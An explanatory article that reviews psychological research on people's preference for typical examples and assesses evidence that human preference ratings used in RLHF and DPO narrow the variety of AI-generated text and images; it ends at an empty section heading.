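# Do human raters favour the most typical example, and does this narrow what AI models depict?

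## Typical examples and how ratings train a model

A generative AI model produces text or images in answer to a written request, called a prompt. Many prompts are underspecified, meaning that many different outputs would satisfy them. Someone who asks an image model for "a bird", for example, gets a picture of one particular bird, although thousands of other pictures would also have fitted the request. Which bird appears depends partly on the material the model first learned from and partly on a later stage of training, in which developers use judgements from people, known as raters or annotators, about which outputs are better.

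Typicality bias is raters' tendency to prefer the more typical of two otherwise equally good outputs. If raters have this bias and training passes it on, a model could answer "a bird" with much the same songbird every time and no longer depict penguins, ducks or herons. Researchers can measure both conditions, but other causes could narrow a model's output in the same way. The argument rests on research into the psychology of categories and into how models are trained on human preferences.

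### Graded categories

Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge something to be. Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, argued in the 1970s that members of everyday categories belong to them to different degrees. Philosophers and psychologists had long held that anything with a category's defining features belongs to it, and that every member belongs equally. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) gave 209 psychology students lists of 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including birds, fruit, furniture and weapons. The students rated each member from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor example, or not a member at all).

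Her instructions told the students to distinguish typicality from liking. She explained that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so, but that a person may well prefer to own the Pekinese. Testing whether people like typical things requires measuring the two separately, since otherwise the claim is true by definition.

Agreement was very high. When Rosch split the students at random into halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.97 or more in every category, and those of students from the west and east coasts of the United States correlated at 0.92 or more. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of students gave the top-ranked member a 1. However, correlations between group averages overstate how much individuals agree, and agreement weakens in the middle of the range. In *Natural categories* (1978), Princeton undergraduates agreed that a chair is furniture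 and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends and often contradicted their own answers from an earlier session.

Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed in *Family Resemblances* that the most typical members of a category are those that share the most features with the other members. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, twenty from each of six categories, with a minute and a half for each thing. They scored each attribute by how many of the category's twenty members had it, then added up the scores of a member's attributes to measure its family resemblance. Ranking the members by this sum nearly reproduced their ranking by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Birds were not among the six categories, but the same account would explain why penguins are rated as atypical birds. They do not fly, perch or sing, and most birds do at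 least some of these.

Rosch and Mervis also found that hardly any attribute was true of all twenty members of a category, yet the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two. For fruit, the counts were 16 and none. People who think of a category through its best examples will therefore take it to be more uniform than it is. Indeed, the students in the study insisted that the members of a category had common features, even when they could not name any. Pictures that show only the typical members would presumably give the same false impression.

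### Four things "prototype" can mean

A prototype is the most typical example of a category, whether a real member or a mental summary. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch (1978) called talk of a single prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" because the data consist of judgements that some members are more typical than others. At least four properties could explain those judgements.

Frequency, the most obvious explanation for why some examples seem more typical than others, doesn't fully account for it. The most common bird by number of living individuals is the domestic chicken, which few people would offer as a typical bird, so counting what exists is not enough. We could instead count what people meet or read about, but those counts also leave something unexplained. Rosch describes experiments with artificial categories in which people saw every item equally often but still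 confirmed the membership of the structurally central items faster. She also points out that "sparrow" can replace "bird" in a sentence about birds twittering on a telephone wire, while "turkey" makes the sentence ludicrous, and that word frequency does not account for the difference.

The average is closer to what Rosch and Mervis measured. Typical members tend to be near the category's mean on attributes such as size, and they combine the features most members have. An average in this sense may not match any actual member.

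For some categories, the ideal predicts typicality better than the average does. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou showed in 1985 that in categories built around a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet, people judge a member typical when it serves the goal well. The best example of a diet food has almost no calories, fewer than the average diet food. Language models may lean the same way. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, short descriptions of particular teachers, salads, hospitals, cars and other things, and asked how average, how ideal and how prototypical each was. For 39 of 46 descriptions, the prototypicality rating differed from the "average" rating in the direction of the "ideal" one. This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because the mean prototypicality rating exceeded both of the others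 in six of the eight categories, and a habit of scoring anything described as a "good example" highly would produce part of the pattern.

Raters may also favour typical examples because they recognise them faster. According to Rosch, people are quicker to judge whether a statement such as "a robin is a bird" is true when the member is typical of its category, and they name typical members first when they list a category. The difference in speed is larger in ten-year-olds than in adults. Ease of recognition could plausibly influence raters who make many comparisons in a session.

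The four properties often coincide, so one word can cover them, but they sometimes differ. The most frequent car on a given street might be a grey hatchback several years old, the ideal one a spotless new convertible, and the quickest to recognize a plain saloon seen from the side. Raters who favoured any one of these would push a model towards fewer kinds of car, but which kinds would depend on the property they favoured. A researcher who measured typicality by counting cars in photographs would miss a preference for convertibles. A preference for the ideal is also hard to separate from a judgement of quality. A rater who picks the better-looking salad, for example, has judged quality, as raters are supposed to. Evidence for typicality bias therefore has to come from outputs matched on quality, and matching is hard when people's idea of a typical example already includes being good.

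### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text or images. The product is a base model: it has not yet learned to follow instructions or to please raters. Suppose that a base model asked for "a bird" gives

- a songbird 60% of the time,
- an eagle 25%,
- a duck 10%,
- a penguin 5%.

These numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real model.

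To collect preferences, a developer has the model produce two outputs for the same prompt and asks a rater to choose one. The two outputs and a label recording the rater's choice make up a preference pair. For example, the outputs might be a songbird and a penguin, equally well drawn, and the rater might pick the songbird.

One rater's choice is noisy, so developers need a rule that connects many choices to an underlying score. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each output a score r and sets the probability that a rater chooses A over B at

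P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The formula also doesn't account for raters' reasons. A rater who chose the songbird for its sharper feathers produces the same label as one who chose it because it looked more like a bird.

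A reward model is a neural network trained to produce these scores. Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen over rejected). The model's purpose is to score outputs that no rater has seen, but this also means that a slight preference in the ratings can spread to those outputs. If raters chose a songbird over a penguin in many pairs, the network might learn to favour songbirds, small birds on branches, or whatever looks most like a standard example of the thing in the prompt. The labels alone do not determine which of these it learns.

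Researchers also use reward models outside training. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, list PickScore and ImageReward, two reward models for images, among the automatic measures that stand in for human judges when developers compare image generators or filter data. They examine an error they call prototypicality bias, in which a scoring model ranks a typical but wrong image above an atypical correct one. In one of their test cases, the correct image shows a penguin in exactly the scene the prompt describes, and the wrong image shows a robin in a scene with the tree stump on the wrong side. Typicality bias, by contrast, is a preference for the more typical of two equally good outputs, and a scoring model could have either bias without the other.

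The last step, preference optimization, trains the generator itself towards outputs that raters or a reward model prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from the preference pairs without a separate reward model, though its derivation starts from the same Bradley–Terry formula. Both methods aim at a compromise, which for a given prompt amounts to maximizing

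average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the tuned model's outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises divergence from the starting model, and the weighted term is called the KL penalty. Developers commonly fine-tune the base model on sample answers first and measure the penalty from that intermediate model, a stage the bird example leaves out.

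The penalty is larger for some departures from the starting model than for others. If the starting model gives a songbird 60% of the time and a penguin 5% of the time, a tuned model that always gave a songbird would have a divergence of log(1/0.6), or about 0.51, while one that always gave a penguin would have a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. The penalty is therefore fairly small when a tuned model gives up variety for the starting model's most common output. How far a slight preference among raters shifts the 60% depends on the size of that preference relative to β.

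### Measuring variety

Researchers call it diversity collapse, or mode collapse, when a model's outputs for the same prompt become far less varied. The apparent size of the drop depends on how they measure variety.

The simplest measure of variety is mean pairwise distance. A researcher draws a batch of outputs for one prompt, uses a separate model to convert each into a list of numbers, and averages the distance between every two outputs. If the distance is 0 for two birds of the same kind and 1 for two of different kinds, the average is the chance that two outputs show different kinds. For the invented base model, that is 1 − (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.1² + 0.05²), or about 0.57.

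The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2022, measures variety as an effective number of distinct outputs. It is calculated from a table of similarities between all n outputs, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. When the table is divided by n, its eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). The score ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when they are all completely different. If similarity depends only on the kind of bird, the eigenvalues are each kind's share of the outputs, and the base model scores 2.8 out of a possible 4. If songbirds and eagles are instead counted as half alike, the same outputs score about 2.5, so Vendi scores are comparable only when they use the same measure of similarity.

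Coverage is the share of a category's real variety that appears in a model's outputs. Unlike the other two measures, it needs a reference list from outside the model, and it depends heavily on how many outputs the researcher draws. The table compares the base model with two other invented mixes, using the four kinds of bird as the reference list.

| Songbird / eagle / duck / penguin | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Expected coverage, 10 outputs | Expected coverage, 1,000 outputs |
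|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 0.75 | 4.0 | 94% | 100% |
| 60 / 25 / 10 / 5% (base model) | 0.57 | 2.8 | 75% | 100% |
| 97 / 1 / 1 / 1% | 0.06 | 1.2 | 32% | 100% |

With a thousand outputs, coverage is the same for the even mix and the lopsided one, because a penguin that appears once in a hundred pictures still counts as present. A person who asks for one bird, or for ten, will rarely see it. Coverage depends just as much on the reference list. There are roughly 11,000 living species of bird, and most of them belong to the long tail, the many members of a category that are each rare. If the list included every species, a model that depicted one species of each of the four kinds would cover less than 0.05% of it, however evenly it divided its outputs among the four.

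## Psychological evidence that people like typical things

Rosch told her students to keep typicality separate from liking. Later researchers measured both and examined how closely they were related, mostly using pictures of faces, animals and manufactured objects. People tend to prefer the typical members of these categories. The apparent strength of this tendency depends a good deal on how researchers measure typicality, and under some conditions people prefer less typical members.

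### Average faces, birds and watches

The best-known result concerns faces. In *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, Langlois and Roggman (1990) averaged digitized photographs of faces and asked adults to judge the individual faces and the blends. In all six samples, three male and three female, the adults found the blends more attractive than almost all of the faces that went into them.

However, blending also smooths the skin, and in these early composites it enlarged the eyes and lips because the outlines of the features did not line up. Rhodes (2006), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, reviewed later experiments that removed such side effects. Some researchers aligned the features before blending or gave every image the same complexion. Others used profiles, so that blending could not make a face more symmetrical. The averaged faces were still attractive.

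Rhodes also pooled 20 studies covering 45 sets of faces. Averageness, or closeness to the population's average face, correlated with attractiveness at 0.52, but part of that came from the studies' methods. The correlation was 0.67 for manipulated images and 0.40 for real faces, and it was higher when the same people rated both averageness and attractiveness. Rhodes considers the best estimate to be 0.37, the correlation for real faces when separate groups rated the two qualities. That correlation accounts for about 14% of the variation in attractiveness.

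Most of these studies relied on people's impressions of how typical a face looks. In the five sets where researchers instead measured a face's distance from the average, the correlation with attractiveness was only 0.09. Rhodes blamed crude measurements, which captured little of a face's structure and nothing of its skin. But *Comparing theory-driven and data-driven attractiveness models using images of real women's faces* (Holzleitner, Lee and colleagues, 2019) measured both shape and colour in 594 photographs, and averageness was again a poor predictor of how attractive 32 raters found the faces. Body mass index and femininity were both better predictors. One possible reason that impressions of typicality predict attractiveness better than measurements do is that people call a face odd-looking partly because they find it unattractive. Having different people rate typicality and attractiveness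 would not remove that problem.

More recent work still supports some preference for typical faces. Kleisner, Tureček and colleagues found that people judged distinctive faces less attractive, while symmetry made no difference (*Distinctiveness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity, affect facial attractiveness*, 2023). The study covered more than 1,500 faces from ten populations (Hedrih, *Revisiting the science of attraction*, 2024).

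Some evolutionary psychologists have proposed that people like average faces because averageness is a sign of a healthy mate. This would not explain a preference for average wristwatches, but Halberstadt and Rhodes (2000), in *The Attractiveness of Nonface Averages*, found a strong relationship between averageness and attractiveness for watches, dogs and birds. Rhodes and Halberstadt (2002), in *Facial Attractiveness*, report that each category had fifty items and about 85 participants. Roughly a third of the participants rated how typical each item looked, a third how attractive it was, and a third how familiar. Typicality correlated with attractiveness at 0.69 for dogs, 0.65 for watches and 0.50 for birds. With familiarity held constant, the correlation fell to 0.13 for watches but only to 0.58 for dogs and 0.47 for birds. People may therefore like typical watches because they look familiar,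 but familiarity does not explain the preference for typical birds.

Typical and untypical birds could also differ in other ways that affect how attractive they are. To address this, Halberstadt and Rhodes (2003), in *It's not just average faces that are attractive*, used image software to vary the averageness of birds, fish and cars, and again found that attractiveness increased with averageness. Whitfield and Slatter (1979) had reported a similar preference among people choosing furniture.

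### Repetition and boredom

People have usually seen typical things, or things like them, many times. Repetition alone can increase liking, which is called the mere exposure effect. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) told 72 people that they were learning to pronounce foreign words and showed them invented "Turkish" words up to 25 times each. He then asked them to guess how good or bad a thing each word meant. He showed each word often to some participants and rarely to others, so that he could compare ratings of the same word. All twelve words received better ratings after more exposures. So did eleven of twelve Chinese-like characters and nine of twelve yearbook photographs, for which he asked how much participants might like the man shown. Ratings of the words and characters rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to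 two would raise ratings about as much as going from ten to twenty.

Zajonc also asked Midwestern high-school students how much they liked various fruits, trees, vegetables and flowers. Of the ten fruits, they liked apples most and mangoes least. The word "apple" appeared in print more often than any of the other fruit names, and "mango" was one of the rarest. He acknowledged that liking could be the cause of frequency rather than its effect, since people may grow many roses because they like them.

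These experiments show that people come to like the particular things they see often. For this to produce a preference for typical things, the liking must spread to similar things, and Gordon and Holyoak (1983) found that it does. After people saw distorted versions of standard visual forms, their liking extended to new patterns and varied steadily with how distorted those patterns were. A typical bird shares features with most of the birds a person has seen, so it should benefit more from this spread than a penguin would.

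Repetition also bores people. A meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles found that liking typically rose with repetition and then fell, except for sounds. For faces, even the initial rise is in doubt. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues at Vanderbilt University, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw some of 48 faces repeatedly and then rated how much they would like each person. The results provided substantial evidence that repetition had no effect on liking. Participants did prefer younger faces, so the procedure could detect a preference.

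### How ease could become liking

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives and identifies something. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) proposed that people find an object more pleasing the more easily they process it. On this theory, repetition, symmetry, strong contrast and typicality make an object more pleasing by making it easier to process.

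A person who has seen many birds has learned roughly what birds look like, so a new bird close to that pattern would take less time and effort to identify. That ease would produce a mild good feeling, presumably because it indicates that recognition has succeeded and that the thing is familiar and so probably harmless. When asked how attractive the bird is, the person would use that feeling as evidence about the bird.

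Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006), in *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind*, tested this sequence with dot patterns, which have nothing to do with mates or health. They made two random patterns of eight dots as prototypes, then moved the dots by varying amounts to produce the members of each category. Sixty-eight students, who never saw the prototypes, studied 80 of these patterns, rated the attractiveness of 120 new ones, and then sorted the new ones into the two categories as fast as they could.

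Students sorted patterns faster and rated them more attractive when they were closer to a prototype. Closeness correlated with attractiveness at 0.37, and at 0.20 once the researchers held sorting speed constant, so ease of sorting could explain part of the preference. Half of the students rated how attractive each pattern was for its category ("for an Ack" or "for a Blub"), and the other half rated attractiveness without reference to a category. Sorting speed and attractiveness were related in the same way in both groups. In a second experiment, 66 students judged distorted squares and diamonds, and the correlations were higher, at 0.80 overall and 0.62 with sorting speed held constant.

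A third experiment looked for physical signs of positive feeling by recording activity in the cheek muscle that produces a smile while 21 students viewed patterns. After seeing 15 distortions of a prototype, students showed more cheek activity for that prototype than for the prototype of a category they had not studied. The difference emerged within the first second, and students also rated the studied category's prototype as more likeable. Seeing an individual pattern once before had no reliable effect on liking, so repetition of that exact image does not explain the result.

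The evidence that people prefer typical patterns because they are easy to sort is weaker. In the first two experiments, the researchers measured ease without varying it independently, so something else about the patterns could have made them both easy to sort and attractive. Ease also left much of the preference unexplained, especially for squares and diamonds. As Winkielman and colleagues point out, people may dislike a distorted square because they judge it to be a poor square.

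How easily people process something can also affect how typical they judge it to be. Oppenheimer and Frank (2007) argue that people learn to use this ease as a cue to category membership and can confuse it with other evidence. If so, a crisp picture of a penguin might look more typical than a blurred one, and typicality ratings of AI images could also reflect the images' sharpness.

Ease of recognition may affect which view of an object people prefer, as well as which object they prefer. In 1981, Stephen Palmer, Eleanor Rosch and Paul Chase showed people photographs of everyday objects from different angles. People largely agreed on which view best showed each object, and they named objects faster from those views. The best view, often called the canonical view, usually showed several sides at once. Raters with this preference could favour the same three-quarter view of a car even if they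 had no preference among kinds of car. But the experiments mainly concerned how well a photograph represents its object, so they are only indirect evidence about what people like.

### When people prefer something less typical

An average face is attractive, but not the most attractive. Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994), in *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness*, compared composites of women's faces. According to Humboldt Face Lab's *The 'Averageness Hypothesis' of attractiveness*, one combined all 60 women in the sample and another combined the 15 whom earlier raters had found most attractive. The researchers made a third by exaggerating the differences in shape between the first two. People preferred the composite of the attractive faces to the overall average, and the exaggerated version to both, although it was the furthest from average. Japanese and Caucasian observers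 had preferences in the same direction.

Some departures from the average make faces less attractive. In *Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness*, Rhodes and Tremewan (1996) used a computerized caricature generator to vary how average faces looked. Attractiveness increased with averageness, and the caricatures were unattractive. This is compatible with Perrett's result if people like certain unusual features, such as those that distinguished Perrett's most attractive faces, and dislike most others.

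*Dissociating averageness and attractiveness* (DeBruine, Jones and colleagues, 2007) separated judgements of normality from judgements of attractiveness more directly. Looking at faces of one type for a while makes that type seem more normal, and earlier studies had found that it also makes it seem more attractive. If attractiveness depended on closeness to the average, the two judgements should change together. In the paper's five experiments, judgements of normality changed as expected, but judgements of attractiveness followed a very different pattern.

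Caricatures are also a problem for a simple version of the fluency theory. In 1987, Gillian Rhodes, Susan Brennan and Susan Carey found that people recognized line drawings of familiar faces faster when a computer had exaggerated the distinctive features than when the drawings were accurate. People use distinctive features to tell individuals apart and typical features to recognize what kind of thing they are looking at. A rater might therefore process a typical picture of "a bird" more easily than an unusual one, but an exaggerated likeness of a named politician more easily than an accurate one. Exaggeration that speeds recognition can also make a face less attractive, so people don't necessarily like what they recognize easily.

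People also like novelty, though its effect can be hard to see because typical things are rarely novel. Paul Hekkert, Dirk Snelders and Piet van Wieringen examined both in three studies of consumer products, published in 2003. On its own, neither typicality nor novelty correlated significantly with how much people liked a product's appearance. But people preferred more typical products when the researchers held novelty constant, and more novel products when they held typicality constant. The two effects were about equally strong and highly significant.

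A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that typicality and novelty correlate at −0.8 with each other and that each correlates at only 0.1 with liking. The correlation between typicality and liking, with novelty held constant, is

(0.1 − (−0.8 × 0.1)) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.1²)) ≈ 0.30.

The simple correlation between typicality and liking is small because raters also like novelty, and typical products are less novel. A researcher who measured typicality but not novelty might conclude that raters did not care about typicality.

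People's preferences also depend on the question they are asked. Zajonc describes work by Harrison, who measured how much one group of people explored various words, characters and photographs and how much another group liked them. The correlations were between −0.60 and −0.69, so people spent more effort exploring the things that others liked less. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, note that one body of research links aesthetic liking to ease of processing and another links it to features that are difficult to process. Raters may therefore choose differently between some pairs of images when asked which is more interesting than when asked which is more pleasant.

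### A rater with two outputs and a few seconds

The correlations can be turned into rough predictions about a rater's choices. If typicality and attractiveness both follow bell curves and correlate at r, the chance that the more typical of two randomly chosen items is also the more attractive is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

Rhodes's best estimate of the correlation for faces, 0.37, implies that raters would prefer the more typical of two faces about 62% of the time. The correlation of 0.50 for birds implies 67%, and the correlation of 0.09 for measured averageness implies only 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 62% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.5.

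Individual raters would probably show a weaker preference, because the correlations come from ratings averaged over many people. The items also differed in ways other than typicality, so some of the preference may disappear when two outputs are equally good. The preference would probably persist in quick choices, because the cheek muscle responded so soon in the dot experiment. However, none of these studies compared quick choices with slow ones, or tested how much raters would set liking aside when told to check that an image matched its prompt.

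Predictions for text are even weaker, because the experiments used faces, objects, patterns and isolated words, which people can take in almost at once. Raters need time to read a story or an explanation, and they may care far more about its accuracy and usefulness than about how typical it is.

The usual way of collecting ratings gives raters little chance to get bored with typical outputs, though boredom might otherwise limit their preference for them. A rater who has chosen a songbird over a penguin may next compare two pictures of a kitchen, and might never see enough songbirds to tire of them. A user who asks the finished model for ten birds could tire of songbirds quickly, but the developer's preference pairs would not show this.

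## Whether raters of text reward typical answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether people who judge written answers favour the more typical ones. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to answers with more predictable wording, even when the answers scored equally for correctness. Chance cannot plausibly explain this result. But predictable wording also tends to be clear and relevant, which are qualities developers want raters to reward.

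### Predictability as a stand-in for typicality

Zhang and colleagues had no human ratings of how typical each answer was, so they used a base model's probabilities. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A base model learns from an enormous amount of text, so an answer it assigns a high probability resembles much of what people write.

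The measure is the average log-probability per token. Suppose an answer has four tokens and the base model, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −2.08, and their average is −1.21 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The closer the average is to zero, the more predictable the answer.

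Rosch's students rated how well a thing represents its category, whereas this measure concerns wording. A story about a penguin told in stock phrases could easily have a higher average than a story about a robin told in unusual ones. If raters reward predictability, training on their choices should make a model's phrasing more uniform, but it won't necessarily make the model write only about typical birds. Wording and content are harder to separate in short answers. If someone asks for the name of a US state, a predictable answer is a state that people often mention.

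### The HelpSteer regression

Zhang and colleagues assumed that a rater's score for an answer is the sum of its true usefulness, a weight α times its log-probability, and noise. An α above zero indicates typicality bias.

Estimating α requires equally useful answers. HelpSteer, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, offers an approximation (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). A single model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt, 37,120 in all. About 200 raters in the United States scored the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues define a correct answer as one that includes all the pertinent facts and no errors.

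From these answers, Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness score. They measured predictability with two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = α × (average log-probability of A − average log-probability of B).

Here P(A) is the probability that answer A has the higher helpfulness score, and P(B) is the probability that B does. They also fitted a model to 28,283 pairs that did not have to be equally correct, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

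| Pairs | Base model | α (standard error) | Rise in win probability, from one standard deviation below to one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,874, equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 (0.07) | 17 points |
| 6,874, equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 (0.07) | 19 points |
| 28,283, adjusted for correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 (0.05) | 28 points |
| 28,283, adjusted for correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 (0.05) | 29 points |

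The last column can make the effect look larger than it is, because it compares answers that are much less predictable than their rivals with answers that are much more predictable. In the matched pairs, an answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival wins about 59% of the time, and one that is one standard deviation less predictable wins about 41%.

The rise in win probability in the table is larger in the full set, even though α is smaller there, because answers in the full set differ more in predictability. The reported odds imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats in the matched pairs and 1.2 to 1.3 in the full set. If two answers are equally correct and one is 0.6 nats more predictable, the formula gives that one a 58 to 60% chance of winning in the matched pairs and about 57% in the full set.

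HelpSteer's raters scored each answer independently, and Zhang and colleagues made the pairs afterwards, so no rater compared two answers. Only one rater scored each answer, according to *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Single ratings are noisy, so two answers that both scored 3 for correctness may not be equally correct. If the more correct answer also tends to be more predictable, some of its advantage will appear in the regression as an effect of typicality.

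### Agreement in four other datasets

Zhang and colleagues then sampled 2,500 preference pairs from each of four other datasets. They counted how often each of five base models, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters, gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one. If predictability and preference were unrelated, the rate would be about 50%.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Agreement, lowest to highest of five base models |
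|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The lowest rate, 51.6% for TL;DR with the base model Qwen3-4B, has a 95% interval of roughly 49.6 to 53.6%, so it is consistent with no preference. The next lowest, 52.4% with Gemma-3-4B, is only just distinguishable from chance. Zhang and colleagues write that all the rates exceed 50% by 4 to 12 points, but these two do not. The other three base models gave 54 to 56% on the same dataset, so raters probably do choose the more predictable summary slightly more often. *Verbalized Sampling* still calls the bias "pervasive" in its abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, but the TL;DR results support that description only weakly.

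HelpSteer2 is better evidence about people. At least three raters from a pool of about 1,000 scored each answer, and they scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other. But agreement rates don't control for correctness, and in HelpSteer2 correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.94, so the preferred answer is usually the more correct one. The two answers also always came from different sources, which included several generations of Nvidia models, Mixtral and human writers. A better model might write answers that are both more helpful and more predictable. Zhang and colleagues explain that they could not repeat the regression because most of these datasets lack separate ratings of correctness and helpfulness, but they could have repeated it on HelpSteer2, which has both.

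GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, so that dataset cannot show a human bias, but its rates are close to those for HelpSteer2. GPT-4 may have learned raters' preference for typical text during training. Alternatively, GPT-4 and human raters may both have chosen better answers, which happened to be more predictable.

### Clarity, length and format

Clarity is the most serious rival explanation for the HelpSteer result. Wang and colleagues used a base model's perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token, to measure automatically how coherent their own model's answers were. They treated low perplexity as a sign of coherence, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as typicality. A test on Reddit posts gives good reason to connect perplexity with coherence, because perplexity under the base model Llama 2 13B distinguished original texts from shuffled versions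 98.5% of the time.

The published regressions adjust only for correctness, so some of the apparent preference for typical text could be a preference for clear writing. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, which correlates with helpfulness at 0.63 but adds little once correctness is included. Correctness alone accounts for about 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness, and adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises the figure to only 73.0%. However, the coherence scores may be poor measures of clarity. In the first round of ratings for HelpSteer2, agreement between raters on coherence was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A base model's probabilities could reflect real differences in clarity that such noisy scores miss.

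Predictability may also reflect faithfulness to the prompt. Many HelpSteer prompts ask the model to summarize, rewrite or extract information from a supplied text, and the average prompt is about 2,500 characters. A base model with the source text in its context will give high probabilities to an answer that repeats names and phrases from that text. Raters who favoured that answer might simply be rewarding it for staying close to the source.

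The obvious remedy is to give raters pairs of texts that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to make such pairs with short stories by Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. First they asked the model for improbable stories, but these were no less predictable than its ordinary ones. Then they raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent. This made the stories less predictable, by 0.77 nats per token on average, but damaged some of them. In one, a river appears on a map, a character asks why it is missing, and someone suggests that it was erased. Finally, they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability.

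The two researchers read eight pairs from the second and third methods without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. Eight pairs are too few to estimate a preference, and the researchers chose four of them for their especially wide gaps in predictability. But the pairs show how readers could favour predictable text because it makes more sense. HelpSteer's answers could contain similar errors, since the model that wrote them also sampled its tokens at random, although its settings excluded the least likely ones.

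Short texts can look atypical merely because they are short, since the first few tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict. When Nik Khah and Bahreini scored stories without the prompt, a one-word story, "Silence", appeared extremely unpredictable at 6.2 nats per token. Including the prompt reduces this problem, but later tokens are still easier to predict because they have more context. If raters like longer answers, they will therefore tend to choose answers whose tokens are more predictable on average, even if they don't care about typicality.

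The total log-probability of an answer has the opposite problem, because every extra token makes the total more negative. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, compared the two measures using four models that had already been trained on preferences. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability per token in 53 to 54% of pairs, but the higher total probability in 40 to 42%. So the same ratings can appear to favour either predictable or unpredictable text, depending on whether the researcher divides by length. Zhang and colleagues estimate α from the average per token, but the formula that connects α to narrower output uses the total.

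Raters seem to prefer longer answers, though how much varies by dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray*, a 2026 analysis of preference data, found that chosen answers were slightly longer and slightly more positive in tone than rejected ones. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is 0.26 in HelpSteer but only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, so length is a weaker explanation for the agreement rates in HelpSteer2.

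Format also affects raters' choices. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that models trained with direct preference optimization learned biases towards length and formatting from real raters' choices. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote on chatbot answers, warns that style affects votes and is hard to separate from genuine preference. Headings and bulleted lists follow standard patterns, so they could both raise an answer's average log-probability and make it easier to use.

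Raters' own explanations cannot show whether they reward typical answers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 49.4% of raters' written reasons contained keywords related to correctness, 49.5% contained keywords related to coherence, and 31.2% contained keywords related to verbosity. The analysis did not include keywords related to familiarity. Also, if ease of reading produces liking, as fluency theory proposes, raters might describe a familiar answer as clear without realizing that its familiarity had influenced them.

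### When readers do not favour predictable text

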